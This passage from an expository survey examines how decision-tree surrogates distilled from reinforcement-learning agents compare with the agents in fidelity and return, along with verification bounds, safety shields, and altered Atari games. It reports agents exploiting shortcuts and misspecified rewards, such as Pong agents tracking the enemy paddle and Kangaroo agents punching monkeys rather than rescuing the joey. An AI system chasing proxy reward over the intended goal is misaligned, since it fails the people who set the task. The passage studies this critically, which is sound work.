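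Some specifications allow a small probability of failure. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that the tree fails during an episode of $H$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the agent's states in which the two disagree. As in Foster and colleagues' bound, the two can fare differently only if they disagree at least once in the episode. The chance of that is at most $H\varepsilon$, so

$$p_{\text{agent}} \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

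Farooq and Iqbal state this bound for their drones and call it vacuous. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.021, the second term is 4.2, and no probability can exceed 1. The trees had a collision probability of 0.3 per cent, and the limit was 1 per cent. For the bound to guarantee that the networks stay within that limit, $200\varepsilon$ could be at most 0.007, which requires a fidelity of at least 99.9965 per cent. The requirement is stricter for a team, because any of the drones might disagree with its tree.

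A counterexample found for the surrogate is easier to check on the agent than a proof is, because anyone can start the agent in the same state and see what happens. Bastani and colleagues did this and found that their network survives the game that its surrogate tree loses. They add that they have no way of knowing whether the network loses other games.

Bewley doubts that VIPER's proofs hold for the network because the tree trains on states the tree itself visits, and the network may visit different ones. But Bastani and colleagues set out to learn policies that people can verify, so the tree is meant to replace the network. It then doesn't matter where the training states came from, because the solver checks every permitted starting state. Their theorems are about the tree, and Bewley is wrong to read them as claims about the network.

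His warning does apply to anyone who keeps using the network and cites the tree's proof. Training the tree on the network's own states wouldn't solve the problem either. In the fire-exit example, the problem would remain even if all 1,000 states came from the robot's own trips.

### Proofs that do cover the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point: a safety proof for a simpler program "does not automatically lift" to the network it came from. Their solution is to run both together. For a pendulum that must stay upright, their simple program sets the control action to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. They then look for a region of states with three properties:

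- It contains every permitted starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- The program never leaves it.

The network controls the pendulum as long as its next action would keep the pendulum inside this region. Otherwise the program's action replaces the network's. This arrangement, called a *shield*, makes the combined system safe whatever the network outputs, provided the model of the pendulum is right. In simulation, the shield never had to replace the network's action.

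Another solution is to make the tree an exact copy of the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for small networks built from a common type of neuron, which outputs zero unless its weighted inputs sum to more than zero. Each neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and the tree can branch on which it is. The paper's theorem guarantees that the tree and the network choose the same action for every possible input, so people can verify the tree and deploy the network.

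The tree was up to 21 times faster to verify than the network on a valley-climbing task and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, but long episodes still took too long. On cart-pole, checking a whole episode at once exceeded the 60,000-second limit for episodes longer than 10 steps. A coarser method, which builds up the reachable states one step at a time, handled 25 steps.

If the environment is a finite model with known probabilities, no surrogate is needed. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool that runs the network on the first state to get its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A *model checker*, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model, then gives the exact probability that the agent meets a specification. It can also calculate the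 highest probability any policy could achieve, which shows how far the agent falls short of the best. Both results hold for the model, which may differ from the real environment.

### Verifying drone teams through their trees

Farooq and Iqbal rejected this last approach because, they say, it can't handle agents that each act on messages from their neighbours. They instead verified the drones' trees against 18 specifications with probability thresholds.

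The model they checked also differs from the trees. In it, a drone takes a leaf's action with a probability based on how often that leaf matched the network in held-out data, and otherwise takes a random action. A model of the whole team would be too large, so they checked two drones at a time, estimating the other drones' behaviour from simulation. They then added up the collision probabilities over all pairs.

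The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 specifications, including all five on safety. To see whether the results carry over, Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. They report the comparison for six specifications:

| Specification | Threshold | Tree-based model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
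| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify an abstraction, not the networks themselves, and they claim no guaranteed bounds. Their claim that safety carries over to the networks is empirical, and the table supports it for three of the five safety specifications. That evidence comes from simulating the networks, which doesn't require any trees. It also applies only to drones that start in random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different results.

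Farooq and Iqbal's results contain two inconsistencies. One specification requires the team to capture at least three targets, with a threshold of 70 per cent, and another requires it to capture all targets, with a threshold of 50 per cent. The task has exactly three targets and both specifications cover the same 200 steps, so the two probabilities should be equal. Yet they count the first specification as met and report only 43.8 per cent for the second. The other inconsistency concerns teams of seven, for which the model gives a collision probability of 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in the pairwise figures could add up to 1.68 percentage points and say that the total would still be well below 1 per cent, but it would be 2.09 per cent.

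Fidelity was 98.2 per cent for teams of three drones, 97.9 per cent for five and 96.8 per cent for seven. It varied far more with how the drones communicate. The networks in the main study send one of 128 fixed messages. Trees for two other kinds of network, which send lists of continuous numbers, had a fidelity of only 86.3 and 84.7 per cent. All three kinds of network performed the task about equally well, with success rates between 70 and 74 per cent.

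Farooq and Iqbal suggest that safety carries over well because only 7 per cent of the disagreements between tree and network happen close to another drone. They may be right, but the percentage doesn't give the fidelity in those states, which are where collisions happen. Seven per cent is about 29 disagreements in the 20,000 test states. Fidelity close to another drone would be 99.4 per cent if 5,000 of the test states were that close, but about 85 per cent if only 200 were.

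## Benchmarks that report both fidelity and return

The direct way to measure how much return a surrogate loses is to run it in the environment and add up its reward. A few studies have done this and also measured the surrogates' fidelity.

### Two Atari games

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports both fidelity and return for agents that play two Atari games. Ms. Pac-Man is a maze game with 9 possible actions, and RoadRunner is a chase game with 18. Each game has three agents, one trained with each of the common algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. The surrogates take as input 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen.

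The method fits each surrogate to very few states. For each pair of actions, it looks for a state on the border between them and records what the agent does there. That gives 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in RoadRunner.

One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man was a logistic model, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. It matched the PPO agent in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched the DQN agent in only 54.7 per cent of states but achieved a slightly higher return than the agent.

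In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) revisited both games and fitted the surrogates to all the states they had recorded while the agents played. They also added LunarLander, in which a spacecraft with four engine commands has to land softly between two flags. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic model | Linear model |
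|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

With the fuller data, the tree for RoadRunner's DQN agent no longer beats the agent. The tree's earlier lead may have been due to the particular 153 states it learned from, or to quirks of that particular agent.

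The linear model does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. If actions 2 and 8 fit the data equally well, it predicts action 5, which may be unrelated to either.

The two scores conflict most clearly for the DQN agent on LunarLander. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0 per cent of states and earned less than half its return, while the logistic model agreed in 73.0 per cent and earned almost twice its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That is right for choosing a controller, but someone who wants to know what the DQN agent does should still prefer the tree. Both models mispredict the agent in more than a fifth of states.

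The percentages also depend on how good each agent was. A surrogate that earns 100 has 45 per cent of the return of an agent that earns 221, but 200 per cent of the return of an agent that earns 50. So the figure of 198.4 per cent may be due more to the weakness of the DQN agent than to the strength of the logistic model.

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took only one action. The Ms. Pac-Man agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the RoadRunner agent chose action 4 in all 278,159. The tree for each agent is a single leaf that copies it perfectly, like the tree for the delivery robot that always goes right. Qian and colleagues set these cases aside because any surrogate can match such an agent. The leaf is still a useful explanation, since anyone who knows that Ms. Pac-Man takes place in a maze can see that an agent that never changes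 direction is playing badly.

Milder repetition can also inflate a fidelity score. One leaf in the tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man covers 76,141 recorded states, and the agent took the same action in 99.7 per cent of them. A score such as 82.9 per cent would be easier to judge if it were reported with the score for always guessing the agent's most common action.

### Trees that beat their networks and trees that fall short

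*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* covers more tasks but reports only returns, not agreement. Its trees could have up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. These are some of the average returns for the unpruned trees:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
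| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander, four engine commands | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most tasks, the tree earned a return close to its network's. It earned much less on the two hardest locomotion tasks, probably because 1,024 leaves are too few to reproduce such complex movement. On LunarLander, the network did much worse than its tree. The study suggests that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. This is plausible, but it is only a guess without agreement rates or an examination of the states where the two differed.

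Pruning the tree had uneven effects on return. For LunarLander with continuous thrust, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 116 lowered its average return from 236.5 to 137.9, but a version with 32 leaves earned 206.4. Returns varied so much between episodes that some of these differences may be noise. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also found that making a policy more readable doesn't always lower its performance and can raise it.

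### Earlier results from Mario and simulated driving

Researchers had seen fidelity and return diverge years before. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) copied a network that played a Mario game into soft decision trees, whose questions have graded answers instead of yes-or-no ones. According to Bewley, they trained the trees to match the network's actions and then measured the reward the trees earned. As the trees grew, their reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the network's. Increasing the depth from 6 to 7 doubled the size of the tree without improving its reward.

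Bewley's other example comes from his own work on simulated traffic. The largest trees predicted the driving policy's choices with over 99.9 per cent accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

The original experiment makes this less striking. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) copied two controllers they had written by hand, not trained agents. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. The 99.9 per cent must refer to this one, because accuracy on the other never went above about 97.5 per cent. Trees that copied the 39-leaf controller averaged only one or two failures (collisions or standstills) in 100 episodes, so "twice as good" can mean a difference of a single failure. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a tree with fewer leaves changes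 its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly, but they didn't test this.

### Why the two scores diverge

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses a discounted version of the identity behind VIPER's weights, with the agent $\pi$ and the surrogate $T$ swapped:

$$J(\pi) - J(T) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s:\,T(s) \neq \pi(s)} d^{\pi}(s)\,\big[Q^{T}(s,\pi(s)) - V^{T}(s)\big]$$

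The sum covers only the states where the agent and the surrogate disagree. The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The bracketed term is the return the surrogate would gain by taking the agent's action once and then following its own policy. Fidelity in the agent's states depends only on the weights, not on the bracketed terms.

A bracket can be very large. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, for example, "always left" lost its entire return at a single cell. Such decisive states hardly affect the fidelity score if they are rare.

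Compounding errors can also enlarge the brackets, because $Q^T$ and $V^T$ include whatever the surrogate loses afterwards. Garrido-Merchán shows this with ordered lists of if-then rules that copy a LunarLander network whose average return is 221. The first lists were trained only on states the network visits. Dividing the measurements more finely raised the agreement on those states, but the spacecraft crashed at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240. When the lists were also trained on the states they reached themselves, as in DAgger, the return rose from −201 at the coarsest setting to 155 at the finest.

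The extra states clearly helped on CartPole but made almost no difference on Acrobot, because the arm can recover from a wrong push on a later swing. On all three tasks, agreement rose with every finer setting. Return mostly rose too, but it dipped at one intermediate setting on CartPole and Acrobot.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* gets the missing states another way, by adding random noise to the network's actions while recording. The noise pushes the pole close to falling, so the data include the network's recoveries, which a smooth run would never contain.

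The bracket can also be negative, which means that the surrogate does better by disagreeing with the agent. This can happen because a small tree ignores exceptions. Suppose a leaf covers 100 similar states, and the agent takes the right action in 95 of them and a wrong one in 5. The leaf assigns the majority action to all 100, so its fidelity is 95 per cent and its action is always right. But if the 5 exceptions are states where the agent correctly stops because a person is standing in the corridor, the leaf has the same fidelity and the surrogate runs into the person.

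### Smoothing in a task with a known optimum

Garrido-Merchán tested this on a small grid game where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute the best return exactly (0.8122). He trained 15 networks until they had almost mastered the game, then fitted a short list of rules to each network's most probable action.

The networks earned about 0.74 when they always took that action. The rules disagreed with them in about 5 per cent of states and earned the maximum of 0.8122 in all 15 cases, so none of the disagreements was a mistake by the rules. Nobody had used the reward to improve the rules, so the gain came entirely from copying the networks imperfectly.

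Counting these disagreements and assuming the worst about each one gives an upper bound of about 990 on the difference in returns, in a game where no return can exceed 1. The formula gives the true difference, 0.073.

The rules can call a built-in routine that finds the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal, while the networks had to learn to find these paths. A tree that used only raw positions might not have corrected as much.

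Garrido-Merchán also stopped training 15 networks early, when taking their most likely action earned a return of only about 0.24. Rules that copied these networks typically earned about 0.60. He then edited the rules and kept only the edits that raised the return. The edited rules were optimal in 14 of the 15 cases, while their average disagreement with the networks rose from 29.2 to 31.5 per cent.

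### Agents that are easier to copy

Two agents that play equally well can produce very different surrogates. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard studied trees that predict the agent's estimate of the return for each action and then take the action with the highest prediction. For each of three tasks, they saved two versions of an agent from different points in training, both of which had reached the same target score. They called a version more robust if they could add more random noise to its estimates before its play got worse. A tree's prediction errors are a kind of noise, so they expected the more robust versions to be easier to copy.

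| Task | Agents' returns (less robust, more robust) | Trees copying the less robust agent | Trees copying the more robust agent | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500, 500 | 15 to 19 | 54 to 75 | 21 |
| Mountain Car | −147, −141 | −200 | −155 to −153 | −200 |
| Acrobot | −78, −75 | −397 to −306 | −352 to −247 | −500 |

The ranges cover four ways of pruning the trees. On CartPole and Mountain Car, trees copied from the less robust agent did no better than random play, and every tree copied from the more robust agent did better. On Acrobot, the more robust agent's trees were clearly better with two of the four pruning methods and clearly worse with one.

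Green and Sheppard use "fidelity" for how close the tree's estimates are to the agent's, not for agreement on actions. By this measure, the Mountain Car trees that never reached the top of the hill matched their agent more closely than the successful trees matched theirs. The two agents' estimates may differ in scale, so the errors may not be comparable. Green and Sheppard think the trees led the less robust agents into states where those agents had never learned to act well.

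With only two agents per task, something other than robustness could explain the difference. But both CartPole agents earned the maximum return of 500, so the poor returns of their trees are not evidence that either agent plays badly.

### What the returns show about the agents

The CartPole network in the pruning study earned the maximum of 500, so its optimality gap in those test episodes was zero. The 12 points its tree lost were therefore all due to copying. In the key-and-door game, comparison with the computed optimum shows that the edited rules are optimal and that the half-trained networks were far from optimal.

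The limit on Pendulum is looser. The reward is never above 0, so the network's −174 is at most 174 below the best possible. But a pendulum that starts hanging down has to lose some reward while it swings up, so the real gap is smaller by an unknown amount.

For most of the other tasks, we can only compare a network's score with those of other policies. The LunarLander tree earned 233 and its network 149, so the network fell short of the best possible return by at least 84, give or take sampling error in the averages. Garrido-Merchán's network, trained with the same algorithm, earned 221 on LunarLander, which also suggests that the first network was weak.

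On HalfCheetah, the tree's return was at least 3,875 below the best possible, because its network earned 3,875 more. The scores don't show how far the network was from the best possible return.

Gymnasium, the software library that provides these tasks, sets a conventional "solved" score for many of them, but agents can score higher. It sets no such score for Walker2d, so the pruning study used 1,500, which is enough for steady walking. The tree passed with 1,815, less than half of its network's score.

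All these verdicts depend on the reward each study counts. In both Atari studies, the software replaces each reward with its sign, so eating a piece of fruit counts the same as eating a pellet. The best player by that measure is the one that collects the most items, and it may not have the highest score in the game.

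## Altered games that reveal right actions taken for wrong reasons

An agent can earn close to the maximum reward in its training environment by relying on a coincidence that holds only there. Nobody can detect this from the agent's return or from the fidelity of a surrogate fitted to it. A readable surrogate can lead a person to suspect that the agent relies on the coincidence, but testing this requires altering the environment so that the coincidence no longer holds and checking whether the agent still performs well. The clearest example comes from the Atari game Pong.

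In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and a built-in opponent, which researchers call the enemy, moves the other. A player scores a point when the ball gets past the other player's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The final score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

### A tree that compares the two paddles

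Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which choose their actions in stages:

1. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle.
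3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks an action from these numbers.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

The Pong agent averaged 17.2, against 14.6 for the human players in the standard comparison. But its tree chose actions mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This is odd in a game about hitting a ball, so Delfosse and colleagues looked more closely at the enemy. They found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6 per cent. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the enemy's is therefore roughly level with the ball as well. The enemy may even be the more dependable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen. (The correlation could be a little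 lower when a trained agent plays, since it wins points by getting the ball past the enemy.)

The tree alone can't establish that the network used the enemy's paddle, because a surrogate can rely on different information from its network, as the power-grid tree did. If the ball and the enemy are nearly always at the same height, a tree that follows the ball and a tree that follows the enemy choose the same action in almost every state. CART would then use whichever input separated the recorded actions slightly better. The two trees can be told apart only in states where the ball and the enemy are at different heights, which are rare in ordinary play.

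### Hiding and freezing the enemy

Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested their agents on two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the enemy is invisible but plays as usual. In LazyEnemy, the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. An agent that tracks the ball could play as before in either version.

With the enemy hidden, the SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of agents trained with PPO and DQN to play from screen pixels. The tree explains why the SCoBots failed, because its main input was missing. Nobody had fitted a tree to the pixel-based agents, so the altered game is the only evidence about them.

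The NoEnemy evidence is weaker than it looks, because pixel-based agents often fail when the picture changes in ways unrelated to tactics, and a missing paddle changes the picture. LazyEnemy is a better test because every object looks normal, and the main change is that the enemy's height stops tracking the ball's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran it on pixel-based agents, most of them trained for 200 million frames. A DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, and a PPO agent's fell from 18 to −15. The score of an agent trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. So dependence on the enemy's movements seems common but not universal among pixel-based agents.

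Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and training a new agent, which could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. It averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, about the same as the earlier agent. It won without seeing the enemy by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

The new agent also lacked some other inputs, such as colours, so its success doesn't isolate the enemy's role. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner experiment in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They distilled a Pong network into a short program with six tests, one of which used the enemy's height. They replaced that height with the ball's and changed nothing else. The edited program scored as well as the original in ordinary Pong and no longer lost its advantage in LazyEnemy. This is good evidence that the unedited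 program failed because it relied on the enemy's height. However, the edit didn't change the network, and the edited program no longer describes it.

Another approach is to prevent the problem during training. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that studies a demonstrator who constantly checks the scoreboard and the enemy's paddle, neither of which the learner can see. The paper reports a method that learns to track the ball in this setting and beats its ordinary counterparts in all 12 Atari games tested.

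### What saliency maps showed

People had examined Pong agents before, mostly with *saliency maps* (also called importance maps), which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their pixel-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. Yet the same agents could not return the ball once the enemy paddle was hidden.

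The maps may still have been accurate, because they mark which parts of the picture matter but not how the network uses them. An agent might judge the ball's height from the enemy's paddle and use the ball only to judge how soon it will arrive. Its map would highlight the ball and both paddles, just like the map of an agent that plays properly.

An earlier reading of a Pong agent was less reassuring, but it too stopped short of the cause. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the latest frame at a time and measured how far the network's outputs moved:

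$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ blurred in the last frame, and $\pi_u$ gives the network's raw score for each action. A large $S$ means the patch matters.

Their agent beat its opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't reach. As the ball approached, the map showed the agent attending to little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". After the winning shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

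They may well have been right, but they didn't test this by changing the opponent, and the map has another possible explanation. This agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the latest one. The memory could already have held enough information to predict the ball's path, in which case blurring the ball in that one frame would change little.

Saliency maps did better in an experiment where the wrong cue was obvious. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the action a strong agent would most likely take, and trained new agents to predict that action. For a control group, the extra pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference. Maps also helped students pick the sounder of two agents. The added pixels had their own place on the screen and were clearly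 not part of the game. The enemy's paddle is harder to spot as a wrong cue because a good player might reasonably watch it.

Attention maps can also predict behaviour, but their predictions need to be tested. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained on three custom versions of Pong that look similar but reward different things. Its maps are credible because they were tested in 100 controlled trials, in which the agents interacted most with the ball that had received the most attention.

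### HackAtari and its human comparison

Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to many games in a benchmark called HackAtari. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, it reads the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it resets the enemy's height to its previous value, so the enemy stands still.

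Earlier studies often tested agents on harder versions of a game, where a drop in score may only reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues wanted *simplifications*, which they define as changes that don't lower people's scores. HackAtari has more than 224 variations across 33 games, and the main experiment used 17 of the games. The paper's text gives the number of variations tested as 30, but a caption gives 32, which is probably correct because the itemised list has 32.

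For the human comparison, people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text gives both 128 and 134 without explaining the difference. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

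The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes. All the agents play from pixels and had trained only on the original games.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite (jumping between ice floes) | Floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
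| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

When every car in Freeway stands still, crossing the road is trivial, but the DQN agent did not cross even once in a typical episode.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The changes to those two games aren't simplifications by the paper's definition, although Blüml and colleagues conclude that all 15 are. People always played the altered game last, so practice probably raised some of their scores, but it can't account for all of the increase in Frostbite, where the average score was more than five times higher.

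To compare players of different strength, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, which is −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The DQN agent scored 39.6 points above random in ordinary Pong and 5.6 above it in LazyEnemy, a drop of 86 per cent. People scored 5.4 points above random in ordinary Pong and 8.4 above it in LazyEnemy, a rise of 55 per cent. But the uncertainty ranges for the two human averages overlap widely, and the DQN agent's raw score of −15 in LazyEnemy isn't far below the human average of −12.2. The comparison suggests that LazyEnemy is no harder than ordinary Pong for people, but it doesn't show that beginners play it much better than the agents do.

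The tree-based SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, though its average across the altered games was still above that of expert human players. The smaller drop can't be credited to the trees alone, because SCoBots receive a list of objects, so a change of colour on the screen has little effect on them whatever form their policy takes. SCoBots also started from lower scores in some games. In Breakout, the two kinds of agent that work from object lists each averaged at most 38 points, while the pixel-based PPO agent averaged 391.

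*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern with a wider range of changes. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. HackAtari can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored in the memory it edits. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games generally scored lower on modified versions and only rarely scored higher.

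### Is the Pong agent at fault?

One could reply that the Pong agent has done nothing wrong and merely generalises badly. It trained to earn reward in ordinary Pong, where the enemy's paddle reliably indicates where the ball is, and the DQN agent's score of 19 in that game is at most 2 points below the best possible. Changing how the enemy moves changes the transition function, so LazyEnemy is a different task, and an optimal policy for one task can be poor at another. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari as a test of generalisation.

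This reply is correct if the standard is reward in the training game. The repaired SCoBot scored 17.5 and the original 17.2, so there is almost no reason to prefer the repaired one based on reward. VIPER's Pong tree had a perfect score of 21, but we can't tell from that score whether it followed the ball or the enemy.

The agent fails by a different standard, which is how well it plays the game people had in mind. Most people who ask for a Pong player want one that moves to where the ball is going, whoever the opponent is. By that standard, the policy was already flawed during training, and the altered game only made the flaw visible. Calling it a "wrong reason" to rely on the enemy's paddle assumes this standard. Someone who needed an agent only for the exact game it was trained on could accept the shortcut.

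Blüml and colleagues take the drops in performance across their altered games as proof that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Using simplifications helps rule out difficulty as the cause, but not unfamiliarity. A network that has never seen a red boxer may not recognise it. People know that a red boxer is still a boxer, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents could not. A drop shows that the agent's choices depend on something the change affected. Identifying what that is requires a narrower test, such as swapping one variable in a program and leaving everything else alone.

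A readable surrogate is most useful for choosing how to alter a game. There are endless ways to do it, and reading the tree narrowed them to a specific one to try. A person still had to understand the aim of Pong to find the tree suspicious, and had to run the altered game to confirm the suspicion.

### Kangaroo and the joey nobody rescues

In Kangaroo, the reward and the intended goal conflict in the original game, so the reply about generalisation doesn't apply. The player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and, according to the game's documentation, is trying to reach her joey, which monkeys are holding captive at the top. But she also gets points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can collect more by staying at the bottom and punching than by climbing. Agents therefore tend to punch. Anyone who watches one play can see that it doesn't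 reach the joey, without needing a tree or an altered game.

The PPO agent in the table scored 13,525 in the original game, over four times an expert human's 3,035. Nobody knows the highest possible score, but the agent does very well by the reward. It scored nothing in the version with no monkeys or coconuts and a clear way to the joey, as one would expect from an agent that had learned to punch but not to climb. The same habit appeared in the games that Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rebuilt, so it isn't a quirk of the original Atari software.

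To get the intended behaviour, Delfosse and colleagues gave their SCoBots extra reward for moving towards the joey. The resulting agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points. Agents without the extra reward averaged 2,777, with large differences between training runs, so the original SCoBots weren't especially good at collecting reward either. The conflict between reward and rescue matters most for agents that can score thousands of points from monkeys.

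Kohler and colleagues found a similar problem in Seaquest, where a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. Their distilled program collected divers but seldom brought them to the surface. Adding one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up once it had a diver raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. They say that the game rewards killing enemies and gives nothing for each diver saved. But the game must also award points for something else, because human players in the HackAtari study averaged 12,192 points in a version with the enemies disabled.

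Rewriting the reward to match the goal can also go wrong. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags while descending a slope. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them and stay there. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again. In one decision from the final tree, the agent turns right because the left flag is too far away on one side, and they present this turn as the correct action for the right reasons. The agent still averaged −6,530, below the human reference score of −4,336, and its scores varied widely between runs.

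## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers exposed the Pong agents' shortcut by changing the game and letting them play again. The designers of an agent that doses patients can't experiment so freely, because they need good reason to think it safe before trying it on anyone. They do have records of what doctors gave and who survived. But they can't compare the agent's policy with the best one, because nobody knows what that is.

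The best-known agent of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to recommend doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. They traditionally give fluids first and add vasopressors if the pressure stays too low, but the right balance is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

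### From records to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, keeping a fifth of them for validation. They turned the rest into a Markov decision process:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a state, and two further states stand for death and discharge.
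3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, one for "none" and four for the quarters of the doses that doctors gave. Two treatments with five levels each make 25 actions.
4. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of 100, and one who died earned −100. The discount was 0.99.
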